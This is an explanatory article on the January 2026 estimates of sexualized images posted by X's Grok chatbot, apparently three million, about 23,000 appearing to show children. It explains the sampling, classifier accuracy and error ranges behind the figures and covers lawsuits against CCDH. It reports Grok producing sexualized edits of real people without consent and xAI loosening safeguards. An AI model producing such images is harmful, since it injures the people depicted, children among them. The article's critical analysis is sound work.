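# How many sexualized images Grok produced: the estimates of January 2026 and how they were made

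## Grok's image editing on X and the figures that came out of it

Between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, posted an estimated three million sexualized images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, published both figures on 22 January 2026 in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*. Another figure often appears beside them: 1.8 million sexualized images of women, from a separate New York Times analysis of the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) presented that analysis on the same day as the CCDH report. The two teams studied largely the same posts, so adding their totals would count many images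 twice. All three numbers are estimates because neither team inspected every image.

At the time, xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, made Grok and owned X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, following President Donald Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company now uses that name, but most documents about the events of January call it xAI.

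### How a request became a public image

Most of the attention went to the Grok account on X, a public account that answers users' questions and requests. A user could reply to a post containing a photo, tag the account and describe a change in ordinary words, without needing the agreement of the person in the photo. The account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone who could read the thread could see it, including that person.

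X also had an "Edit image" button. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how, on the web version, the button appeared when a user moved the pointer over a picture, and how it opened a text box for the desired change. X did not notify the person whose image it was. The user received the edited image and could then post it. The Grok app and website were separate products, in which users generate images and video outside the public feed.

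Conger and colleagues got their count of Grok's images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. The app and the website have no comparable public stream, so neither estimate covers them. CCDH also couldn't tell how a given image on X had been made, because its researchers collected neither the requests nor the original photos. Its estimate of three million therefore includes both edits of existing pictures and images that Grok made from a written description alone.

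### From the first requests to the restrictions

Users were asking Grok to undress women well before the surge. Maiberg (2025) first reported this in the technology site 404 Media on 6 May 2025. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, had noticed the requests, and Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that dozens of users appeared to be making them. Grok refused to show anyone fully nude, but it would reply with a picture of the same woman in lingerie or a bikini. It began refusing such requests later that month, according to Digital Camera World, but the refusals did not last.

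Part of the reason may lie in decisions inside xAI. In a Washington Post investigation of February 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported that xAI loosened its safeguards on sexual material while Musk pressed for users to spend more time with Grok. They drew on documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. xAI had originally advised several teams to skip sexual content when reviewing material, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it, but had changed that rule by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of the undressing requests. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images. X's usual defense against child abuse imagery compares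 pictures with a database of known ones, so it would not automatically catch a newly edited picture. Much of this rests on former employees, some of them anonymous, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions. Siddiqui and colleagues also cite the figures of three million and 23,000 but credit both to CCDH, so retellings of the investigation, such as Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, add no independent support for either number.

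Users of X's mobile app had been able to edit pictures in other people's posts since at least April 2025 by pressing and holding the image, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025). In late December, before the surge, X added a visible button to the web version and Musk advertised it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, dates the announcement to 24 December, while the post by Musk that PetaPixel reproduced is dated the 25th. Time zones may account for the difference.

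Accounts also differ on when the surge began, so the two studies start on different days. CCDH's study period starts on 29 December, the day it says the feature "exploded in popularity". Conger and colleagues date the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another sexualized joke image. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many. CCDH's total for its eleven days is 4.6 million, so if both teams counted the same way, the two extra days at the start added only about 200,000.

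That timing suggests that Musk's posts may have set off the rush, but it doesn't establish that they did, because the button was only about a week old and the trend was already growing. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, attributed the surge in complaints to the button instead. The daily totals can't separate the two causes.

X first restricted the feature on the night of Thursday 8 January, US time. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that users had until then been able to generate and edit images on X for free, within daily limits. After the change, the Grok account told them they needed a paid subscription. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January, while CCDH and Harrison Dupré date it to 9 January. The discrepancy seems to come from the time difference, since NewsNation's *Grok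 still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* (2026) placed the change on Thursday night, when it was already Friday in Europe.

The limit applied to the Grok account's replies. NewsNation found that people who did not pay could still use the "Edit image" feature, and the separate app and website went on making images for free. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called the move "insulting" and "not effective", and a spokesperson for the British prime minister's office said it merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The limit did cut the number of images significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. Both studies end on 8 January, so they describe the period of free access, and their daily averages cannot meaningfully be extended to later weeks.

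X went further on 14 January, when its safety team announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) also quoted a promise to block users from generating such images of real people "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". When the Times published its estimate eight days later, the Grok app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

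### Sexualized, nonconsensual and illegal images

Public discussion of the three million figure often confuses three descriptions of an image that require different evidence. CCDH counted an image as *sexualized* if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual pose or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. A reviewer can apply this test by looking only at the picture. The bikini picture that Musk shared of himself would probably meet it, although he clearly did not object to the picture. A cartoon of a real woman in a sexual pose would not meet it, because a cartoon is not photorealistic.

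A *nonconsensual* intimate image is a sexual or intimate picture of a real person, made or shared without that person's agreement. To identify one, a researcher has to know whether the person exists and what he or she agreed to, which the picture alone seldom shows. CCDH wrote that its findings do not show how many images lacked consent, or how many started from a photo that was already sexualized. Many people undoubtedly had not agreed. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who demanded on 5 January that a sexualized image of her be deleted, and who said she had given no permission. But such complaints don't show what share of the images lacked consent, and calling all three million nonconsensual goes beyond what CCDH measured.

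Some regulators nevertheless cared most about consent. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X Corp. and xAI had violated the country's federal private-sector privacy law. The commissioner concluded that the image tool had launched without proper safeguards, which allowed users to create and share sexualized deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people) without those people's consent. The finding concerns how the companies handled personal information, and it doesn't depend on whether the true total was two million or four million.

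Whether an image is illegal depends on the country as well as the picture, and X's measure of 14 January reflected this by including blocking by jurisdiction. In Britain, the online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. Three weeks later, Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) described reports of sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, "which may amount to criminal offences".

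The same caution applies to CCDH's figure of 23,000 sexualized images of children, which is not an estimate of how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) Grok produced. CSAM is the legal category of illegal sexual imagery of minors. Its definition varies between countries, and it is narrower than what CCDH counted, which included images of children in revealing clothing. CCDH's researchers also took steps to avoid viewing any CSAM. Musk's statement in January that he knew of no "naked underage images" also concerned a narrower category, so it does not directly contradict the CCDH figure.

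### How a sample becomes a total

CCDH drew a *random sample* of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million, which were too many to realistically check one by one. In a random sample, every image in the collection has the same chance of being picked, regardless of who requested it or how many people saw it. The share of sexualized images in the sample is therefore a fair guide to the share in the whole collection. A set of 20,000 images that users had reported to X would be far less useful, because people report the pictures that upset them.

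*Extrapolation* estimates the total for a whole collection by multiplying the share found in a sample by the size of the collection. About 65 percent of the sampled images were sexualized, and 65 percent of 4.6 million is roughly three million. Each image in the sample represents about 230 on X. CCDH found 101 sexualized images in the sample that appeared to show children, and 101 times 230 is a little over 23,000. The estimate for children is more sensitive to classification errors, because one error among the 101 images shifts it by about 1 percent, while one among the nearly 13,000 images behind the three million shifts that estimate by less than 0.01 percent.

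Judging even 20,000 images by eye takes a long time, and the Times worked with 525,000, so both teams used *classifiers*, AI models that sort images into categories such as sexualized or not. A classifier can flag a harmless image or miss one that belongs in the count. If these two errors are equally common, they cancel out in the total; otherwise the total is too high or too low. A larger sample reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't correct a model that mistakes sportswear for underwear. Human checks can reveal such errors, and both teams did some. CCDH's researchers reviewed the images that appeared to show children, and the Times reporters reviewed a selection of the posts their models had sorted.

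## Who made the three million estimate, and how

CCDH is a campaign group that also does research. It studies hate, misinformation, antisemitism and child safety on the large platforms, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). It also presses companies to ban people who, in its view, spread hate or falsehoods. Philanthropic trusts and members of the public fund it. *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), a summary of the Grok study by the legal news service MLex, calls the group Anglo-American. It has offices in London and Washington.

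Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, speaks for it in public. JURIST also calls him its founder, though four other people set up the company in October 2018 under the name Brixton Endeavours. One of them, Morgan McSweeney, later became chief of staff to the British prime minister Keir Starmer. Ahmed has long criticized Musk publicly. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A on being sued by Elon Musk*, he said that owning the platform let Musk "shape perceptions of his companies and shape perceptions of him".

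When CCDH published its Grok estimate in January 2026, Musk's company was still pursuing CCDH in court, and the US government was trying to make CCDH's chief executive deportable. Readers may reasonably wonder whether an organization in that position wanted a large number.

### X's lawsuit over data collection

The dispute between CCDH and X goes back to 2023, when CCDH reported that the company had failed to remove racist, homophobic and antisemitic comments by subscribers to Twitter Blue, the platform's paid tier (MediaPost, *Musk Seeks To Revive Battle With Hate Speech Researchers*). X sued CCDH that summer.

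X's claims against CCDH included breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, according to a post that Gowri Nayar co-wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The contract was X's terms of service, which X said CCDH had broken by scraping (collecting posts automatically). X did not sue for defamation, the usual claim against someone who publishes damaging falsehoods. It also sued the European Climate Foundation, which it accused of lending CCDH a login to an analytics service that held X's data.

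X said CCDH's reports had cost it "tens of millions" in advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. That claim fit poorly with a case about data collection, because advertisers who leave after reading a critical report are reacting to its contents. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024 in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2024). He applied a California law that allows early dismissal of suits over statements on matters of public interest. According to Reuters' *Musk's X Corp appeals dismissal of lawsuit against anti-hate group*, he found it "evident" that X had sued to silence critics and punish them for their speech. He also pointed to a similar suit X had brought against Media Matters, another watchdog, in November 2023.

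Civil liberties groups had backed CCDH in a joint brief, arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains. EFF wrote afterwards that the decision "sets precedent" protecting critics of powerful institutions. That slightly overstates its effect, since one district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

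X appealed in April 2024. It argued that its claims concerned unlawful access to its data, and that CCDH had engaged in activism, not newsgathering, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. In a later brief, quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), X complained that Breyer had turned "vanilla" contract claims into a defamation claim it had never made. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in autumn 2026, apparently on 30 September. The judges seemed skeptical of X, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the two nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

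Breyer's decision protects CCDH's right to publish its figures. But X never brought a defamation claim, so three years of litigation have produced no finding on whether CCDH's research was accurate.

### The US government's measures against Ahmed

On 23 December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. It accused them of working to censor speech or of unfairly burdening US technology companies with regulation, The News reported in *US judge halts detention of anti-disinformation British campaigner*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to suppress American viewpoints, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia article *Imran Ahmed and the Center for Countering Digital Hate*. European governments objected that monitoring groups made the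 internet safer by pushing companies to act against illegal content, including child sexual abuse material.

Ahmed is British but lives in Washington as a permanent resident, with a wife and child who are US citizens. Permanent residents don't need a visa to stay, so the danger for him was deportation. The government relied on an immigration provision that lets it deport noncitizens on foreign policy grounds. Ahmed sued on 24 December, arguing that officials were punishing him for research and advocacy that the First Amendment protects. The next day Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The MTSU article notes that the order did not discuss the First Amendment.

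In July 2026 a federal judge blocked the government's policy of using visa denials and deportation against foreign nationals who study disinformation and hate speech, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026). On 8 September, however, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own suit. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appellate ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the earlier restraining order in force for five business days so that he could appeal.

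The appellate ruling was probably the one Sundaram (2026) reported on 21 July in *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*. The federal appeals court in New York held that a district judge had no jurisdiction over the detention of Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident and pro-Palestinian activist, and that the matter belonged in immigration court. If Preska meant this ruling, the obstacle for Ahmed was which court could hear his case, not the quality of CCDH's research.

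CCDH, which had asked Preska to extend Ahmed's protection from detention, responded in Sarah K's *We will not be silenced* (2026). The post quotes Ahmed citing the Grok study as an example of the work that had made him a target. He said the research "found" that Grok generated three million sexualized images, 23,000 of them "depicting" children. He did not mention that the study gives both figures as estimates and describes the 23,000 images as appearing to depict children.

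### What the disputes imply about the number

The visa ban came six days before the period CCDH studied began, and the lawsuit was older, so neither can have been a response to the Grok estimate. CCDH already had powerful opponents when it did this work, and probably little wish to make Musk look good. It also had a strong reason to avoid a blunder, since an obviously false figure would have helped X in court and Rubio in public. These motives are not evidence that three million is too high or too low.

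A researcher who wants a big number has little room to inflate it when sampling images at random or scaling up the result. There is more room when deciding what counts as sexualized, choosing the dates, setting up the AI tool and writing the headline.

The complaints about CCDH's earlier research are more useful here than the lawsuits because they concern method. X alleged that CCDH was an activist organization that had "manipulated" the data it scraped, a charge no court has tested. X also objected to CCDH's sample sizes. For the Twitter Blue report, CCDH's staff reported 100 hateful posts to the platform and found that it failed to act on 99 of them. X's lawyers replied that 100 posts could hardly represent a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day. But CCDH was testing whether the company acted on hateful posts once somebody reported them, and 99 failures in 100 are meaningful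 evidence of that. The objection would be decisive if CCDH had been measuring how much hate there was on X.

Facebook made a better objection in August 2021, after CCDH attributed up to 73 percent of anti-vaccine content on Facebook to twelve people. Monika Bickert, then the company's vice president of content policy, answered that the study covered only 483 pieces of content from 30 groups and did not explain how CCDH had chosen the groups. She said the twelve people accounted for about 0.05 percent of views of vaccine-related content. The two percentages are compatible, because hers covers views of all vaccine content, including favorable posts, while CCDH's covers only anti-vaccine posts. But her objection to the sample is sound, because 30 selected groups can't establish a share for the whole of Facebook.

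Ahmed responded to the broader charge of censorship in September 2026, saying that "Transparency and accountability are not censorship". His reply defends CCDH's right to campaign but doesn't address an objection about samples. The Grok study is less open to that objection because CCDH drew its 20,000 images at random from the whole collection instead of choosing where to look.

### The collection and the sample

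The Center for Countering Digital Hate started from a total of 4.6 million images over eleven full days. MLex's summary gives the total as "more than 4.6 million".

If this total were 10 percent too high, the estimate of three million would also be 10 percent too high, however carefully CCDH had sorted the images. The New York Times count offers a rough check, because its figures for the days before and after the surge began suggest a total of between 4.4 and 4.8 million images for CCDH's whole period.

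The three million estimate is a count of images, not of victims or users. If one user asked for ten versions of the same photo and Grok posted all ten, the collection held ten images. Each image counted equally, no matter how many people saw it.

CCDH drew 20,000 images from this collection, or about 0.4 percent. The reliability of a random sample depends mainly on how many images it contains and hardly at all on what fraction of the collection that is. A sample of 20,000 would give nearly as good an estimate for a collection of 46 million images as for one of 4.6 million.

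### What CCDH counted as sexualized

A photorealistic image could count as sexualized if it showed a sexual pose or situation, revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. The clothing criterion is the broadest, since it includes ordinary beach photos and pictures of swimmers on a podium, whatever their purpose. The pose criterion also covers sexual camera angles and can include images of fully dressed people. It requires more judgment, because people may disagree about when an angle becomes sexual.

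Including swimwear is defensible because bikini pictures were at the center of the trend, and a definition that required nudity would have missed much of what people were complaining about. But the total therefore also includes pictures to which nobody objected. CCDH's examples are mostly more extreme than a beach photo. They include people in transparent bikinis and a degrading picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister. These examples show that Grok posted images of this kind, but not how common they were. The results table has one figure for all sexualized images and one for those that seem to show children, but no separate figure for ordinary swimwear, so readers can't work out from it how common the more extreme images were.

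The definition also leaves out cartoons, however explicit, so three million is not a count of all the sexual images that Grok posted.

### The AI tool and its score

An AI tool sorted the sampled images. CCDH reports that it reached an F1 score of 95 percent. This score combines two measures of accuracy. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that the tool was right to flag, and *recall* is the share of the images it should have flagged that it did flag. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

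F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 95 percent, about 650 of the 12,995 images the tool flagged would not belong in the count, and the tool would have missed about 650 that did belong. The two errors would cancel, so 12,995 would still be the right total, even though the tool had misjudged about 1,300 images.

A precision of 91 percent and a recall of 99 percent also give an F1 score of about 95 percent, but the tool then flags too many images and the total comes out too high. With the two figures reversed, the score is the same but the total comes out too low. An F1 score of 95 percent therefore shows that a tool makes fairly few errors, but not whether they make the estimate too high or too low.

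The F1 score of 95 percent should also be compared with a baseline of 79 percent, not zero. If 65 percent of the images really were sexualized, a useless tool that flagged every image would have a precision of 65 percent and a recall of 100 percent, which gives an F1 score of 79 percent. CCDH's tool did much better than that.

CCDH describes manual review only for the images of children, so the three million estimate relies on the AI tool. MLex's phrase "AI-assisted classification and manual review" could suggest that someone looked at every flagged image.

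### From 12,995 images to 3,002,712

CCDH published these results:

| | All sexualized images | Those that appear to show children |
|---|---|---|
| Number among the 20,000 sampled | 12,995 | 101 |
| Share of the sample | 65% | 0.5% |
| Estimated total on X | 3,002,712 | 23,338 |

The first column of figures is enough to reconstruct the calculation. Dividing 3,002,712 by 12,995 gives about 231.07, the number of images on X that each sampled image represents. Multiplying that by the 20,000 images in the sample gives 4.62 million, so CCDH must have used a more exact total than the 4.6 million in its text. The figures for children confirm the ratio, since 101 times 231.07 is 23,338. The rounded figures, 65 percent of 4.6 million, give 2.99 million, less than half a percent below CCDH's estimate.

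The arithmetic is therefore sound, but the method is not precise enough to justify all seven digits of 3,002,712. If the tool had flagged one more image, the estimate would have been 3,002,943. It is better to say "about three million", as CCDH's own headline does.

CCDH also gives a pace of 190 sexualized images a minute. This is an average over all eleven days (3,002,712 images divided by 15,840 minutes), and the pace was not steady. If the Times count is right, about 95 percent of the images appeared in the last nine days. Assuming the sexualized share stayed at 65 percent throughout, the average for those nine days would be about 220 a minute.

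### What CCDH did not record

CCDH had neither the users' requests nor the original photos, so it is unclear how many of the three million images came from Grok undressing people. If a user turned a photo of a colleague in office clothes into a bikini picture, the result would count. So would a picture of an invented woman in a bikini, or a swimwear model's photo of herself in which she had asked Grok to replace only the background. With the original photos, CCDH could have distinguished the colleague's case from the model's, and the requests would have shown what the users wanted. Neither would have fully settled the question of consent, because a stranger's request can look identical to one from the person in the photo.

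CCDH is open about these limits, but it sometimes presents its findings in a way that suggests more than the study can support. Its page introduces the rate of 190 images a minute with the words "After introducing a one-click editing feature", which could lead readers to attribute all the images to that feature. The timing fits, and the feature may well account for most of the images, but the study contains no data that could show its share.

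Some coverage could easily lead readers to conclude that all three million images were altered photos of real people, which CCDH did not establish. MLex's headline changed CCDH's "sexualized images" to "sexualized deepfakes", and "deepfake" normally implies a real person. SpaceDaily, which carried a report by the news agency AFP, described users altering pictures of real people and then gave the figure of three million.

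## How far off the three million could be

CCDH's results table gives the total as 3,002,712, with no margin of error. The ranges below, which aren't CCDH's, come from applying standard formulas to the counts it published. These formulas can account for random sampling error and, to some extent, the AI tool's mistakes, but they can't be used to check whether the collection of 4.6 million images was complete or whether CCDH defined "sexualized" appropriately.

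### The luck of the draw

Conger and colleagues describe CCDH's method as "a statistical model", which makes it sound more elaborate than it was. CCDH found a share in its sample and multiplied. A different 20,000 images, picked just as randomly, would have given a slightly different share. A *confidence interval* is the range of values compatible with a sample, given this luck of the draw. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the usual 95 percent margin is:

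margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between a sample's share and the whole collection's. About 95 percent of large random samples have a share within 1.96 standard errors of the whole collection's. CCDH's tool flagged 12,995 of 20,000 images, so p is 0.64975, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points and the margin is 0.66 points. That puts the share in the whole collection between 64.3 and 65.6 percent. Multiplying by 4.62 million images gives 2.97 to 3.03 million.

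The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so each extra image improves the estimate less. A sample of 1,000 would have left a margin of about 137,000 images either way. The sample of 20,000 gives a margin of about 31,000, or 1 percent of the estimate. Quadrupling the sample to 80,000 would only have halved the margin, to about 15,000.

This formula becomes unreliable for shares close to 0 or 100 percent, so DiMattina, Sobral and Nemer (2026) used the Wilson score interval instead in *Dictionary classifier validation results for "Amplifying the storm"*, a supplement to a study of climate disinformation on Telegram. For a share of 65 percent in a sample of 20,000, the two methods agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

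The formula also assumes that CCDH picked each image separately, which fits its description of a random sample of images. If CCDH had instead picked users at random and taken all their images, the real margin would be wider, because users often asked for several pictures, which may well have resembled each other. Bouchaud (2026) collected a separate set of 20,000 Grok images for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, and found that only about 8,500 users had requested them.

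The interval covers only the share of all 4.6 million images that the tool would have flagged, so it does not account for the tool's mistakes.

### The AI tool's mistakes

On the day the study came out, a reporter for the technology site Engadget wrote in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that CCDH's use of an AI tool "may warrant some degree of caution". The caution is reasonable, because the tool's mistakes could shift the total about ten times as far as sampling error could.

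The flagged number times precision gives the number of images that the tool rightly flagged. The actual number of sexualized images times recall gives the same number. Setting the two equal gives the correction that a count like CCDH's needs:

actual number = flagged number × precision ÷ recall

CCDH's main text reports only the F1 score of 95 percent, which many pairs of precision and recall would produce. If precision were perfect, recall would have to be 0.95 ÷ 1.05, or about 90.5 percent, and the same holds the other way round. Those two cases mark the limits:

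| Precision | Recall | Implied total on X |
|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 100% | 2.72 million |
| 91% | 99% | 2.76 million |
| 95% | 95% | 3.00 million |
| 99% | 91% | 3.27 million |
| 100% | 90.5% | 3.32 million |

An F1 score of 95 percent is consistent with a true count of about 2.7 to 3.3 million sexualized images. Sampling error widens the range only slightly, to between 2.69 and 3.35 million. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, since few tools make only one kind of error. Reporting precision and recall separately would narrow the range considerably.

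The F1 score is estimated from a test, so it has its own margin of error. DiMattina and colleagues calculated that margin for their classifier with the delta method, because F1 doesn't combine precision and recall by simple addition. Testing on more images makes the margin much smaller. A recall of 95 percent has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way when measured on 200 sexualized images, and about 1 point when measured on 2,000.

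The range of 2.7 to 3.3 million also depends on the assumption that the tool did as well on the 20,000 sampled images as it did in its test. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating how common something is with a classifier whose inner workings are unknown, treats this kind of assumption as a choice researchers must make and defend. They measure the classifier against correct labels, then apply the result to the full collection, which works only if something about the classifier stays the same between the two. The paper, which tested the approach on toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, warns that a wrong assumption about what stays the same leads to errors in the final estimate.

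The main risk to CCDH's estimate is that its test set may have had a different mix of images from Grok's output. Suppose the test contained 1,000 sexualized and 1,000 harmless images, and that precision and recall were both 95 percent. The tool would have missed 50 of the sexualized images and wrongly flagged 50 of the harmless ones, an error rate of 5 percent for each. If it made errors at the same rates on Grok's images, 12,995 flagged images would imply about 13,330 actual ones and a total of 3.08 million, which is close to CCDH's figure.

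Now suppose the test contained 1,800 sexualized images and only 200 harmless ones, again with precision and recall of 95 percent. The tool would have missed 90 sexualized images and wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones, or 45 percent of the harmless images in the test. Harmless images were more common in Grok's output than in the test, so the same error rate would have inflated the count much more there. Only about 7,600 of the 12,995 flagged images would be sexualized. Adding the sexualized images the tool missed and scaling up from the sample would give a total of about 1.85 million.

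Nothing suggests that CCDH ran such a lopsided test. If it tested the tool on random images from its own sample, the obvious method, the mix was right and the problem disappears. But CCDH doesn't describe the test images alongside the F1 score, and the example shows that the score means little without that information. The difficulty of the images also matters. A tool that easily tells explicit pictures from office portraits can still struggle with sports bras, evening dresses and gymnasts, and Grok's images probably included many borderline cases.

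A hand check of randomly chosen images from the sample would remove most of this uncertainty. Bouchaud did one with 100 images from the AI Forensics collection and reported that it confirmed the shares the AI model had found. A check of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it could detect that a tool was badly wrong but not that it was off by 5 points. Checking 1,000 images would cut the margin to about 3 points.

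### Whether 4.6 million was the right total

Any error in the total of 4.6 million images throws the estimate off by the same proportion, and CCDH's main text doesn't explain how the images were counted. MLex describes the total as the number of images Grok publicly posted on X. The Times got its own, similar count from the analytics company Tweet Binder. The Engadget reporter advised caution about the AI tool, but added that many outside analytics services reportedly have reliable data because they use X's API, the interface through which programs retrieve posts. That is a good reply to doubts about the total, but it doesn't show whether the tool sorted the images correctly.

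X lets developers query the number of posts an account made each day, going back through the full archive. The Grok account also answers questions in text, so the posts with pictures have to be separated from the rest. Tweet Binder's standard reports put links and pictures in a single category, so a careless count could be too high.

Deleted posts, by contrast, could make the estimate too low. According to Tweet Binder's *API Access*, the company's service searches the whole X archive but removes deleted posts and excludes private accounts. Excluding private accounts hardly matters here, since the Grok account is public. But images that disappeared before anyone collected them are missing from the total, and they were probably sexualized more often than the ones that stayed up, because victims complained about sexualized images and X removed some of them. A loss of 5 percent of Grok's images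 before CCDH's collection would put the true number of sexualized images at about 3.16 million if the lost ones resembled the rest, and about 3.25 million if all of them were sexualized.

Nobody has published the actual rate of loss. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) found that nearly 120 million posts, 81.4 percent of those in a number of older collections, could still be retrieved. The collections went back as far as 2012, so the posts had had years to disappear. Far fewer would normally disappear within a few days or weeks.

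CCDH seems to have avoided part of this loss. Engadget noted that only 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, so CCDH or its data supplier must have recorded the other posts before they disappeared. CCDH also found that images from removed posts remained reachable through their direct web addresses, so researchers who had saved the links could still examine them. The count may still have missed posts deleted within minutes or hours.

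A collection can miss even posts that stay up. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested the archive search that Twitter, as X was then called, offered to academics. One set of searches returned 799,033 posts, and the same searches repeated within hours returned 799,027. The researchers also looked for posts they knew from an older sample, and concluded that the search returned all or almost all the posts still on the platform.

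An earlier test of the same archive search had a much worse result. In August 2021, researchers used it to try to retrieve whole conversations for *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020). Most of the replies were missing from all nine conversations that the search returned, and in one case it found 15 of 2,464. This is relevant because the images in question were mostly replies to other people's posts. But the researchers searched by conversation, whereas a count of Grok's images needs only the posts of one account. They also suspected that Twitter had not finished preparing its database for the new search, and the better result came seven months later. Both tests predate Musk's purchase of the platform, so neither shows how complete the archive was in January 2026.

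Services that collect posts live face a different problem, which is that they may not receive every post. *Variation across Scales* (2020) studied how Twitter's live stream dropped posts when the volume exceeded its limits. Grok posted almost six images a second on average during the nine days the Times studied, and presumably more at busy hours. If a supplier lost posts this way, the sexualized share would probably stay about the same, but the total would be too low.

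CCDH's total closely matches the Times count, so a large error by either team alone is unlikely. The match is weaker evidence that the collections were complete, because both may depend on the same archive and would then have the same gaps.

X could check the total against its own records, but neither X nor xAI answered the Times's request for comment. The news agency AFP received an automated message from xAI that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to SpaceDaily, which criticized the media but did not dispute the method. Outsiders have trouble checking the total. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh wrote that X had blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, and that the EU had fined X partly over researchers' access to public data.

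### How much depends on the definition

Two careful teams with a perfect tool and a complete collection could still publish very different totals, because they could disagree about whether an image of a woman in an ordinary bikini is "sexualized". CCDH counted such images. If a stricter definition excluded a tenth of the images CCDH counted, the total would fall by 300,000, about as much as in the worst case for the tool's errors. Excluding a quarter would lower the total to 2.25 million, and excluding half would lower it to 1.5 million.

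Nobody seems to have published the breakdown that would show which of these is realistic. CCDH, Bouchaud, and Conger and colleagues did not separate ordinary beachwear from more explicit pictures. Bouchaud's figures come closest. In the AI Forensics collection, 53 percent of all images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. That share would be about 2.4 million of CCDH's 4.6 million images. The comparison is loose, since Bouchaud's images date from 25 December to 1 January and overlap with CCDH's period on only four days. Still, it suggests that clothing alone could account for most of CCDH's three million.

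Reports on Grok's output also suggest that most of the three million were probably pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, though many of those could also have been sexual in pose or in other ways. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Grok typically refused nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothing. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) calls the output of Grok Imagine, xAI's separate image and video generator, "vastly more explicit" than the images the Grok account posted on X.

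No definition of a sexualized image is neutral. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that moderate images, tests them under several policies for the same kind of content, including a general standard for social media, a strict family-safe one and one for lingerie advertising. It lists bikinis and swimwear as a feature that can trigger blocking, and artistic context as a possible exemption. A picture that breaks the family-safe rules can be acceptable in a lingerie advertisement. An accurate count under one of these two policies would therefore differ widely from an accurate count under the other.

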